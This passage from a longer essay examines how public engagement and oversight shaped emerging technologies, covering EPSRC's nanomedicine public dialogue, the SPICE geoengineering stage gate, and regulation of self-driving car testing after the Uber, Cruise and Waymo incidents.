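The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British funder of nanotechnology research, tried a more direct approach when it planned a call for large projects on nanotechnology in healthcare. The call was worth £15 million of a £50 million programme (Corbyn, 2008, *Special deliveries get smaller*), far too little to cover the whole subject, so the council had to choose one or two areas. Richard Jones, a Sheffield physicist who advised the council and had chaired the Nanotechnology Engagement Group, wrote on his blog beforehand that the council would consult researchers and industry, as usual, and also ask members of the public which area to choose (Soft Machines, *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*).

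Jones later gave a full account in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. Academics, doctors and companies first helped identify six possible areas. In spring 2008 the research company BMRB recruited 22 people in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, and brought each group together twice. A steering committee of experts, including Jones, approved the reading material. Scientists, social scientists and council staff came to the workshops, and many participants took the staff's presence as a sign that the council was serious.

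The groups saw some merit in all six areas but had clear preferences. They ranked them by asking, in effect, whether a technology would give people more control over their own health:

- Early diagnosis came first, because people who learn of a disease in time can change how they live.
- Better-targeted drugs for serious diseases came second, because they promised fewer side effects.
- Surfaces that kill microbes, materials that help the body to regenerate, and the discovery of new drugs came lower. According to Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, people were lukewarm about drug discovery because they thought it would mostly benefit drug companies.
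- Theranostics caused the most misgivings. These are devices that would sit inside a patient, measure chemical levels and release treatment automatically. Scientists were excited about them, but participants thought they handed too much control to a gadget.

In Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), Jones notes that participants strongly supported nanotechnology in medicine and thought too much caution could make the field stagnate, so they did not dislike new technology in general.

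About a dozen experts on the council's advisory team made the final recommendation. They picked early diagnosis and drug delivery, the two areas the public had ranked highest, and the council announced the call in June.

It is harder to say how much the public's view contributed. Corbyn reported in *Times Higher Education* that the council had declined to fund some research largely because of public objections. Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, disputed this in a letter to the magazine (Blackwell, 2008, in *Hang on a nanosecond!*). He wrote that the dialogue was one of several influences on the focus of one funding call, and that researchers could still apply for money in every area of nanotechnology through the usual routes. Jones made a similar complaint in the comments on Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*, adding that the dialogue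 had not changed the total amount of money available.

But Jones also said that the public had given the council "something to think about which was not obvious". The experts had not expected the resistance to theranostics, so the dialogue probably helped keep it out of the call. Early diagnosis and drug delivery might well have been chosen anyway. Nobody published what the advisory team had preferred before it heard from the public, so we can only guess how the dialogue affected the other five areas.

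The council also promised to tell applicants and reviewers what participants had hoped for and feared. Jack Stilgoe, then at Demos, praised the exercise but said the real test would be whether the research projects looked any different.

The council's dialogue led to a decision much more directly than the NanoJury did. The council controlled the money, had a deadline for deciding, and asked a question that participants could answer with a ranking. Doubleday and Teubner (2012), in *Public Dialogue Review*, examined six dialogues that British research councils had commissioned, including this one. They concluded that decision-makers had taken part in some way in every dialogue that had a positive effect. This is plausible, but they judged that all six dialogues had some effect, so they had no failures for comparison. The interviews they cite from a separate evaluation of the healthcare dialogue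 are more informative. Research council staff had found the ranking useful, but the participants' reasons for it more useful, presumably because a reason such as wanting control over one's own health can guide later decisions too.

Much of the evidence on these exercises comes from people who were close to them. Robert Doubleday helped to coordinate Cambridge's part in the NanoJury and co-wrote the 2007 review that assessed it. He was also involved in the healthcare dialogue, which he later reviewed. Jones advised the council whose dialogue he praised. Both were open about their involvement and reported failures, but an outsider might have judged the exercises more harshly.

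Doubleday and Teubner also found that lay people gave much the same answers whatever the technology. People usually supported the research on certain conditions, wanted it to meet social needs, did not want business to set the agenda, and asked for regulation to develop alongside the science. Doubleday and Teubner advised research councils to start from these answers and consider whether they needed a new dialogue. If they are right, another general consultation is unlikely to tell a funder much. Participants voiced their misgivings about theranostics because they had a specific device to think about.

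### Arguments about going upstream

After the NanoJury, Singh doubted the whole approach. The jurors had told the organisers that they worried about crime, drugs, education and the prospects of local teenagers, but most of the scientists and policymakers involved listened only to what they said about nanotechnology. "It doesn't matter how far you move upstream if the stream is polluted," he wrote, meaning that consulting people early does not by itself make research address their needs. He proposed starting with a community's problems and bringing in specialists to work on them, for as long as people remained interested.

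People can still care about a technology they would never have raised themselves. One juror told Gavelin and colleagues that nanotechnology was very general, but became "a whole different debate" once the discussion turned to medicine or cars. The government was also going to spend money on nanotechnology whether or not anyone in Halifax had heard of it. The healthcare dialogue addressed part of Singh's objection by choosing a subject that matters to almost everyone. It didn't address the rest, because participants could move money between kinds of nanotechnology but not from nanotechnology to youth clubs. A research council could not have let them fund youth clubs, because its budget is for research.

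Lord Taverne, a Liberal Democrat peer who chaired the pressure group Sense about Science, objected from the opposite side. In a letter to *Nature* in November 2004, he rejected the demand to involve the public in setting research priorities. He wrote that science, "like art, is not a democratic activity", and that nobody decides by referendum whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Wilsdon replied in openDemocracy that this was a straw man, because he was not proposing that lay people vote on scientific questions or sit on every funding committee.

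Wilsdon has the stronger argument here. Scientists are the right people to judge whether a theranostic device would work, but not whether patients would want one, and they had guessed wrong about what patients wanted. The lay participants were also modest about their role. One told Gavelin and colleagues that it was good to add to experts' caution, but that taking the decision themselves "would be a step too far". Taverne's doubts about lay people's knowledge are more convincing when the task is dividing up a budget. Doubleday and Teubner accept that lay people are not experts in the trade-offs between research areas, and in another of their six cases some participants found ranking types of research too difficult.

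Jones mentions a stronger version of the objection, which concerns authority more than knowledge. The science minister is accountable to Parliament for the science budget, while the few members of a citizens' jury are accountable to nobody. This would be a good reason not to let 88 people decide how to spend £15 million, but it is a weaker reason not to consult them, particularly as the alternative was to rely on a dozen experts who were also unelected.

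te Kulve and Rip had a more practical complaint. They read the 2007 review as showing that the early British projects had been non-committal, with vague aims, no clear issue at stake and too few participants with the power to change anything. In their view the reviewers had listed what good engagement needed without explaining how to achieve it. They recommended more preparation, so that organisers would know before the first meeting what was still open and who could act on the results. The healthcare dialogue supports them, since the council had settled most of this in advance. But te Kulve prepared his own workshop on drug delivery very carefully, and no large drug company came. Preparation helps an organiser to identify the people with power, but it can't make them attend.

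Davies, Macnaghten and Kearnes (2009), in *Deepening Debate on Nanotechnology*, reached a similar view after a three-year European project. They called for discussion of research already under way to replace open-ended talk about what nanotechnology might do for society. But a concrete question usually leaves out a lot. Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden (2007), in *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics*, used the NanoJury to argue that early engagement should ask people about values and the kind of future they want, not just hold the usual discussion of risk sooner. The NanoJury let its members discuss such questions, and produced a recommendation about leisure time that no official could act on. The research council got an answer it could use, but only by offering six options that experts had helped to select. Participants still asked who benefits, but had no way to influence ownership.

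Critics also object that the word "upstream" suggests innovation flows in a line from the laboratory to the shops, so that the public can join only at the top or the bottom. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon reply that its supporters do not believe this, and that technology and society shape each other throughout. The picture is still misleading in practice, because public debate was early for some uses of nanotechnology and late for others. While the academies were calling nanotechnology upstream, skin creams containing nanoparticles were already on sale, and participants in several projects were surprised to learn that labels did not have to mention them. What people say at one point can also go out of date as a technology develops, which is a reason to repeat the exercise, as the NanoJury's members had asked.

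They had also asked for juries on private research, where a public body has far less control. Unilever chose to work with Demos on focus groups about nanotechnology in hair products, toothpaste and food, but Parr saw few signs that other businesses knew how to bring public opinion into product development. He wondered how even a well-meaning company could stop work on a product because of vague ethical concerns and justify that decision to its shareholders.

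## The SPICE geoengineering experiment and its stage gate

In 2008 the research council EPSRC asked the public about nanotechnology in healthcare before choosing what to fund. Two years later it agreed to support SPICE, a project on cooling the planet, and only afterwards arranged to find out what people thought of it. But it held back the money for the most contentious part until a panel from outside the project had reviewed that part.

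In the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project, researchers at several British universities investigated whether people could cool the Earth as large volcanic eruptions do, by putting particles that reflect sunlight into the stratosphere. This is a form of geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale manipulation of the environment to counteract climate change. Most of the project was laboratory work and computer modelling, but its engineers also wanted to test a way of delivering the particles, through a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a giant balloon.

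The team planned to start at a twentieth of that size. A helium balloon would lift a one-kilometre hose above a disused military airstrip at Sculthorpe in Norfolk, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *No SPICE in our skies, say environmental justice groups*. The team would pump up about 150 litres of water and watch how the balloon and hose moved in the wind.

The test would have used two baths of water, too little to affect the climate. People objected because of what it might lead to. Reflecting sunlight leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans keep becoming more acidic. Once countries had started, they would have to continue, because stopping while carbon dioxide levels were still high would bring rapid warming. One country's decision could also change another's weather, and no international body was responsible for deciding who could do it. Campaigners feared that even research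 would give politicians an excuse to delay cutting emissions. The balloon test prompted all these arguments because it would have been Britain's first outdoor trial in this field.

The case for going ahead was reasonable. Matt Watson, the Bristol volcanologist who led SPICE, pointed out that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, so the idea did not depend on a hose. Nothing about the test would have been hard to reverse. In terms of the control dilemma, the technology was still easy to control because almost nobody had invested in it.

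### Designing the gate

SPICE came out of a "sandpit", a five-day event in March 2010 where researchers, most of whom had never met, devised projects and competed for money. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) interviewed attendees for *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*. The organisers had invited applications from specialists in ethics and governance but selected only two social scientists. Duncan McLaren, who then ran Friends of the Earth Scotland, raised the ethics of geoengineering at the start. One participant recalled that the subject then disappeared until "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded".

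The funders therefore put a stage gate in front of the balloon test. Companies use stage gates to decide whether a product is worth developing further, and mostly ask about engineering and sales. Richard Owen, an environmental scientist who had moved into research policy, wrote criteria for SPICE that also covered its social implications. He was one of the developers of responsible innovation, a framework with four dimensions, which University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly* defines roughly as follows:

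- Anticipation means that researchers try to foresee the effects of their work.
- Reflexivity means that they keep examining the assumptions built into it.
- Inclusion means that they discuss it with a wide range of other people.
- Responsiveness means that those in charge can change its direction in the light of what they hear.

Two of these share names with Johan Schot's tests for constructive technology assessment. Responsiveness requires more than his third test, social learning, because a project team can learn a great deal without changing what it does.

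The gate's criteria were more like a first draft of this framework, although Durham presents the gate as an application of it. Owen began presenting his ideas on responsible innovation to an EPSRC advisory panel in 2010, and the gate's panel met in June 2011. He, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe set out the four dimensions in a report in 2012 and a paper in 2013, by which time they had SPICE to learn from.

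| What the SPICE team had to show | Closest dimension | Panel's view in June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| It had identified the test's risks and could manage them | Ordinary safety management | Met |
| The test complied with regulations | Ordinary safety management | Met |
| It could explain the project's nature and purpose clearly | Inclusion | More work needed |
| It had described future uses and effects, and would keep them under review | Anticipation and reflexivity | More work needed |
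| It had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought | Inclusion | Met for the public, more work needed on interested groups |

No criterion matches responsiveness exactly, though EPSRC told the panel to check that the team could respond to concerns. Most of the responsiveness came from the gate, because the team could not fly the balloon until the funders released the money.

### What 32 people thought

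The panel needed evidence of public opinion, and EPSRC asked Nick Pidgeon's group at Cardiff University to collect it. The group belonged to a separate geoengineering project that came out of the same sandpit, and it kept its distance from SPICE, partly because it feared that environmental groups would see it as compromised.

*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes workshops with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. Recruiters approached them in public places and said only that the discussion would be about responses to climate change. On the first day, the participants compared geoengineering with cutting emissions and adapting to warming, and then looked at four geoengineering techniques. For homework, they explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. They first heard about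 SPICE on the second day, which was a half-day. They drew up their own questions and put them to an engineer from the project.

The organisers thought facilitators in an earlier British dialogue had kept bringing up whether geoengineering was natural, so they avoided the subject unless a participant raised it. They also avoided describing geoengineering as an emergency measure, because that would have made it awkward to object.

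Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. In their report to the research councils, *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research*, Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011) called this "reluctant acceptance" and warned against reading it as support for geoengineering. A man in Nottingham asked why anyone would test a delivery system before finding out whether the technique worked. Another participant there said a mechanical test did not bother him much, and a woman called Jane replied, "Yeah but if it works they're gonna do it." Others saw that a small trial could never reveal the effects of a full-scale one. They wanted governments to start work on international rules immediately, and research councils to weigh ethics and governance as heavily as engineering when awarding money.

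Several of them did not want to make the decision themselves. Meredith, in Cardiff, said she would not want to be asked, because if people voted for the test and something went wrong, she would be partly to blame.

The study had only 32 participants, all from one country. Pidgeon and his colleagues reported that people's mood improved when the discussion moved from geoengineering the planet to testing a balloon. Participants could accept the test as long as they considered it separately from its purpose, although some kept returning to that purpose. The campaigners who later opposed SPICE refused to separate the two.

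### "Pass pending"

Macnaghten chaired the panel, which met on 15 June 2011. The other four members were McLaren, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers. They questioned the SPICE team at length. Owen, who watched, told Murphy and colleagues that the scientists had to wrestle with ethical and social issues for the first time, "and it was exhausting for them". Another observer thought one of the scientists was very frustrated at having to answer such questions at all.

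The panel's verdict was "pass pending". It wanted a plan for communicating with the public, a continuing review of the risks and uncertainties of reflecting sunlight, and proper discussions with interested groups. One member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel had agreed that failing one criterion would mean failing the whole review, which created some pressure to choose "pass pending" rather than "fail". Another member was uneasy that the panel was judging a balloon rather than geoengineering, and later wrote to EPSRC asking for something more meaningful to review next time.

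The day after the verdict, Watson wrote on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), that the team had passed, pending further work on the three points. On 14 September the universities of Bristol and Cambridge and one of the research councils announced that the test would probably take place within months. They cited the stage gate as evidence that the researchers were acting responsibly, although the team had not yet passed it.

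The ETC Group, which had called for a moratorium on nanoparticles nine years earlier, quickly published an open letter asking the government and the research councils to suspend the project. ETC Group's *Say No to the Trojan Hose* (2011) reported that more than 50 organisations supported the letter as of 26 September. The signatories argued that other countries would take the test as a sign that Britain was "not negotiating in good faith to reduce emissions". On 29 September the research councils delayed the test, at first for six months, so that the team could consult more widely. The government then rejected the campaigners' request, saying that decisions on individual projects were for the research councils (Geoengineering Politics, *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE*, 2011).

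Macnaghten and Owen reviewed the episode in *Nature* that November. They argued that the funders should have set up the gate before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria. Watson (2011) largely agreed, but said the team had announced the test in order to be open about it and had needed clearer signals from the panel.

### One phrase, several meanings

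Murphy and colleagues think the confusion over the verdict has implications for responsible innovation more generally. They borrow the idea of a "trading zone" from Peter Galison, a historian of physics who had asked how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders managed to work together when they understood their subject so differently. He concluded that they developed a simplified shared language, good enough to coordinate a particular piece of work, without agreeing on the rest.

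Murphy and colleagues found something similar among scientists, social scientists and officials at EPSRC. "Responsible" appealed to all of them because Owen and his allies used it to mean looking after the future rather than taking the blame for the past. "Innovation" suggested opportunity, which reassured scientists who expected social scientists to get in their way. When EPSRC adopted the framework as policy in 2013, it changed the four dimensions to "anticipate, reflect, engage and act", and Owen said EPSRC felt more comfortable with those words.

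"Pass pending" worked in the same way, letting the panel, the team and the funder part on good terms. Murphy and colleagues say calling it a fudge would be simplistic, because people with such different interests needed a phrase they could all accept.

That is a fair account of the meeting, but unlike a conversation, a gate produces a result that somebody has to act on. The vague verdict helped cause the September announcement, which helped cause the row. A plainer verdict, such as "not yet", would have been less pleasant to deliver but would probably have caused less trouble. Murphy and colleagues interviewed only five people who had taken part in the review, but they had not been involved themselves, unlike the scholars who had written every other critical account of the case by then.

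### What stopped the balloon

The panel never met again. In the middle of May 2012 the SPICE team announced that it was cancelling the test. (Some later accounts put this in June or October, but Watson's own statement is dated 16 May.)

Durham University wrote in its document that the responsible innovation framework "led to the withdrawal" of the experiment. It wrote the document for a national assessment that rewards British universities for showing that their research has had an effect outside academia, so it had good reason to make a strong claim. Others close to the project explained the withdrawal differently.

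Watson gave three reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012), and said that he was speaking for himself. First, there were still no international rules for such research, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, there was a patent application for the delivery technology. Third, discussing both matters properly would take time, and the test was becoming less useful each month because its results were meant to improve computer models during the project. Postponing it again would therefore amount to cancelling it.

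The patent caused the most embarrassment. In *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*, Cressey (2012) reported for *Nature* that the applicants were Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer who led the balloon work, and Peter Davidson, a consultant. Davidson had been one of the sandpit's mentors, who advised on which projects to fund. The two had applied before anyone proposed SPICE, but the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Davidson said that EPSRC knew he might have some intellectual property, and that he had stayed out of the sandpit's discussions of SPICE. Another mentor said he had not known about the application and was not happy to find out. Cressey found no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly. Hunt said that engineers routinely patent things, that any income would go to climate charities, and that he would be more worried if oil companies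 held the patents.

Pidgeon and colleagues state that the patent was the main reason for the cancellation, but Hunt emphasised the stage gate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, he said that EPSRC had told the team not to spend the money until it gave the go-ahead, that this had taken a very long time, and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, who had directed the sandpit, said that the team had never cleared the gate and that this was enough reason to postpone the test.

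The campaigners' influence on the delay is harder to judge. Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* places the delay after a petition by 60 organisations, but that sequence does not show that the petition caused it. Watson insisted that the decision to delay came before the campaigners' letter arrived. He also wrote, in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011), that the panel had recommended the delay and that the team supported it. But the panel had asked for the same extra work in June, and by Watson's account it had then let preparations for the test continue. The main change by late September was that newspapers had reported the plan and people had begun to object. The controversy probably made the funders firmer, even if the letter arrived too late to affect the decision.

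So the record supports a smaller claim than Durham's. The gate delayed the test, and the delay was serious because the test had a limited useful life. The panel did not reject the experiment and might well have approved it. The team had already met the safety criteria and the part of the last criterion that concerned the public, and had begun talking to environmental groups. But without the gate, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, around the time the team learned about the patent. The delay allowed time for the other problems to emerge, and the researchers then called off the test themselves.

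The rest of SPICE continued. Hunt's group flew kites instead, without water, to see how the wind affected the string.

### Money and an outside panel

The gate had more effect than most earlier exercises because EPSRC held money the team needed. The SPICE scientists had to appear before the panel and answer its questions, whereas drug companies could choose not to attend te Kulve's workshop on nanomedicine. The scientists also could not just acknowledge the views they heard and carry on, as the British government did after the GM Nation? debate.

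It also mattered that the reviewers came from outside the project. A panel of engineers from the team's own field would presumably have checked the ropes and approved the flight. But the panel was not independent of the funder. EPSRC appointed it, wrote its instructions and chose as chairman a member of its own advisory panel on societal issues. McLaren had spoken at the sandpit, and he and Owen both advised the project that ran the public workshops. These connections do not seem to have made the panel lenient, but they mean that the gate depended on the funder wanting a serious review. EPSRC wanted one partly because it remembered the trouble over GM crops.

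SPICE's single gate also came at an odd point, before a physically trivial step. The Oxford Principles, a set of rules for geoengineering research that includes public participation and independent assessment, came from academics who recommend a gate at every stage from first concept to deployment (REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*). Under that scheme, SPICE would have faced questions about patents and purposes at the sandpit, before anyone had designed a balloon. EPSRC's 2013 policy was broader than the SPICE gate but less strict. For example, in that year's competition for doctoral training centres, EPSRC encouraged applicants to include training in responsible innovation.

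### Later proposals

Harvard's SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was more ambitious than SPICE. Its researchers wanted to release no more than a couple of kilograms of mineral dust about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019. The team then arranged a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021, to test the equipment without releasing anything.

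Nobody had consulted local residents. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. The advisory committee recommended suspending it until after public engagement in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight. The researchers had a review body much earlier than SPICE did, but they repeated the mistake of choosing a place and a date before talking to the people most likely to object.

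In California that spring, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda to study how to brighten clouds. City officials had not known beforehand. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable risk to health, but the council voted in June 2024 to stop the work.

Britain returned to outdoor experiments in May 2025, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, announced a £57 million programme on cooling the climate. Five of its 21 projects included possible outdoor experiments. In one, a Cambridge-led team would send tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back without releasing any. ARIA said that before any outdoor work, it would publish an assessment of environmental effects and the researchers would have to consult local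 people. It also appointed an oversight committee under Piers Forster, who had led the project that ran the SPICE workshops.

These arrangements follow the lessons Macnaghten and Owen drew in 2011 fairly closely, since the conditions were in place from the start and applied to a whole programme. Like the SPICE stage gate, they depend on researchers needing the agency's money. Stardust, a start-up developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025 from private investors, which no research council can withhold.

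## Self-driving cars and learning on public roads

Companies developing self-driving cars did not depend on research councils for money, but they needed public roads. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate how people use them. California began requiring permits for tests in 2014. When Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit in December 2016, the state cancelled the cars' registrations. Uber moved them to Arizona, where companies did not have to apply for a permit and the governor welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads". Regulators have learned about this technology mainly by watching it in traffic, so self-driving cars are a good test of the case for acting early.

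### Machine learning and social learning

When a self-driving car makes a mistake, its maker can use the recording to improve the software in the whole fleet. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), Jack Stilgoe argued that this is no substitute for social learning among users and regulators. Training makes software better at a task the company has defined, but people still have to decide whether that is the right task, how safe is safe enough and who should answer for a crash. Most of the lessons also stay inside the company, which Stilgoe called the privatisation of learning.

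His main example was Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla hit a lorry while its Autopilot software was in control. Brown had used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes, with his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. Tesla soon changed the software across its fleet. Investigators learned less, because they could tell from the data Tesla gave them that the car had not detected the lorry, but not why. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly advised drivers to read their manuals.

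Brown had chosen to buy the car, but other people on the road had not agreed to take part in what Stilgoe considers an experiment. BOKU (2019), a Vienna university, reported that he described the industry's history in a lecture as "innovation without permission". Voters had elected the governors who opened the roads, and nobody asks pedestrians to approve learner drivers either. But learner drivers have to follow public rules on supervision and pass a test, and Arizona asked for nothing comparable from companies.

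Stilgoe's first proposal in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2018) was data sharing. He wrote that investigators should not have to rely on a company's goodwill, and called for compulsory crash recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. He also wanted companies to learn from one another's data, and supported NHTSA's call for them to record and analyse near misses. He discussed a proposal by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London for a regulator that would test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Such a regulator would have to ask what the cars were safe enough for, and he thought that required a public debate about their purpose.

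Companies regard driving data as a commercial asset, and public reporting can miss most of what is happening. In 2016 Tesla told California that four test cars had driven 550 miles. Tesla said its customers had by then driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot, but this driving did not count as testing.

### The Tempe crash

Stilgoe's essay was going to press when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. Stilgoe later wrote in *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) that she "did not know that she was part of an experiment".

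The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
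| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

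The sensors worked, but each time the system reclassified Herzberg it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The driver was supposed to notice the danger during that second, but the system gave no warning. The system was also not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision that full braking could no longer prevent.

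Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before impact. Phone records showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. They also found that Uber had made inattention more likely. Each car had carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Vasquez had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who supervise a machine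 that usually works tend to stop watching it. A camera pointed at the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers. The self-driving division, which had more than 1,000 staff, did not have a safety department.

The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction, and that Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight contributed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

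Uber could have found most of these problems before anyone died. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside marked crossings. An outside engineer with access to the test plan could have asked how the car would handle them and why Volvo's automatic braking was off. Uber dealt with both points within nine months. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a 25 mph limit and Volvo's braking switched on, and its simulation showed that newer software would have avoided the crash. Tempe is therefore a strong argument for expert review before testing, but a weaker one for upstream engagement. A mini-public might have asked about jaywalkers, but it would have been very unlikely to find a fault in how the software tracked them.

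### Which rules changed

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but did not change the rules for anyone else. In November 2019, the NTSB pointed out that other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, did more. Its officials said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance the state published in July 2018. Companies had to explain how they would train operators and keep them attentive. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so because they valued its approval.

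The board asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company testing on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, although 62 held test permits in California alone. NHTSA did not make the assessments compulsory, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. This gave Stilgoe part of what he wanted, because outsiders can now count crashes. But companies do not have to share the sensor recordings and records of near misses that would help their rivals avoid the same mistakes.

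California already had separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. These work rather like stage gates, except that the regulator withholds access to public roads rather than research money. California also requires companies to report how often their software disengages or a human takes over, but critics have pointed out that a company can improve this figure by letting the software continue when it should stop.

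### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operating under a California permit. The car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and did not mention the dragging. They later said they had played the full video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA.

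The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the chief executive resigned the next month. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the same year. Other companies now have a strong reason to be candid with regulators. But the regulators had depended on Cruise to show them what its car had done, the weakness Stilgoe identified after Brown's death.

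### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has produced the best evidence in favour of deployment. In September 2026 it said that over 271 million miles without a driver, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

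Waymo's researchers have described in several papers how they compare its cars' injury crashes with those of human drivers. For Waymo, they count every crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, they divide the injury crashes in police records by estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They then raise the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police.

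The published numbers imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo over the same distance, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. If the latest figures include the same adjustment for unreported crashes, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would do better than the benchmark. Comparing crashes per mile also ignores the extra traffic from robotaxis driving empty between passengers.

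In July 2026 an outside study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) objected that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact figure of 68%, but problems with the data are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on city streets.

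Deaths are harder to assess because they are so rare. RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have only now driven about that far, and they have been in fatal crashes, though they did not necessarily cause them.

### The freeway ban

The average can also be low even when the cars keep making the same mistake. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of Highway 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction (date from Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

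On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that there had been no collision. The ban covers driverless tests as well as passenger service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, the second time in 2026 that safety problems had interrupted them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

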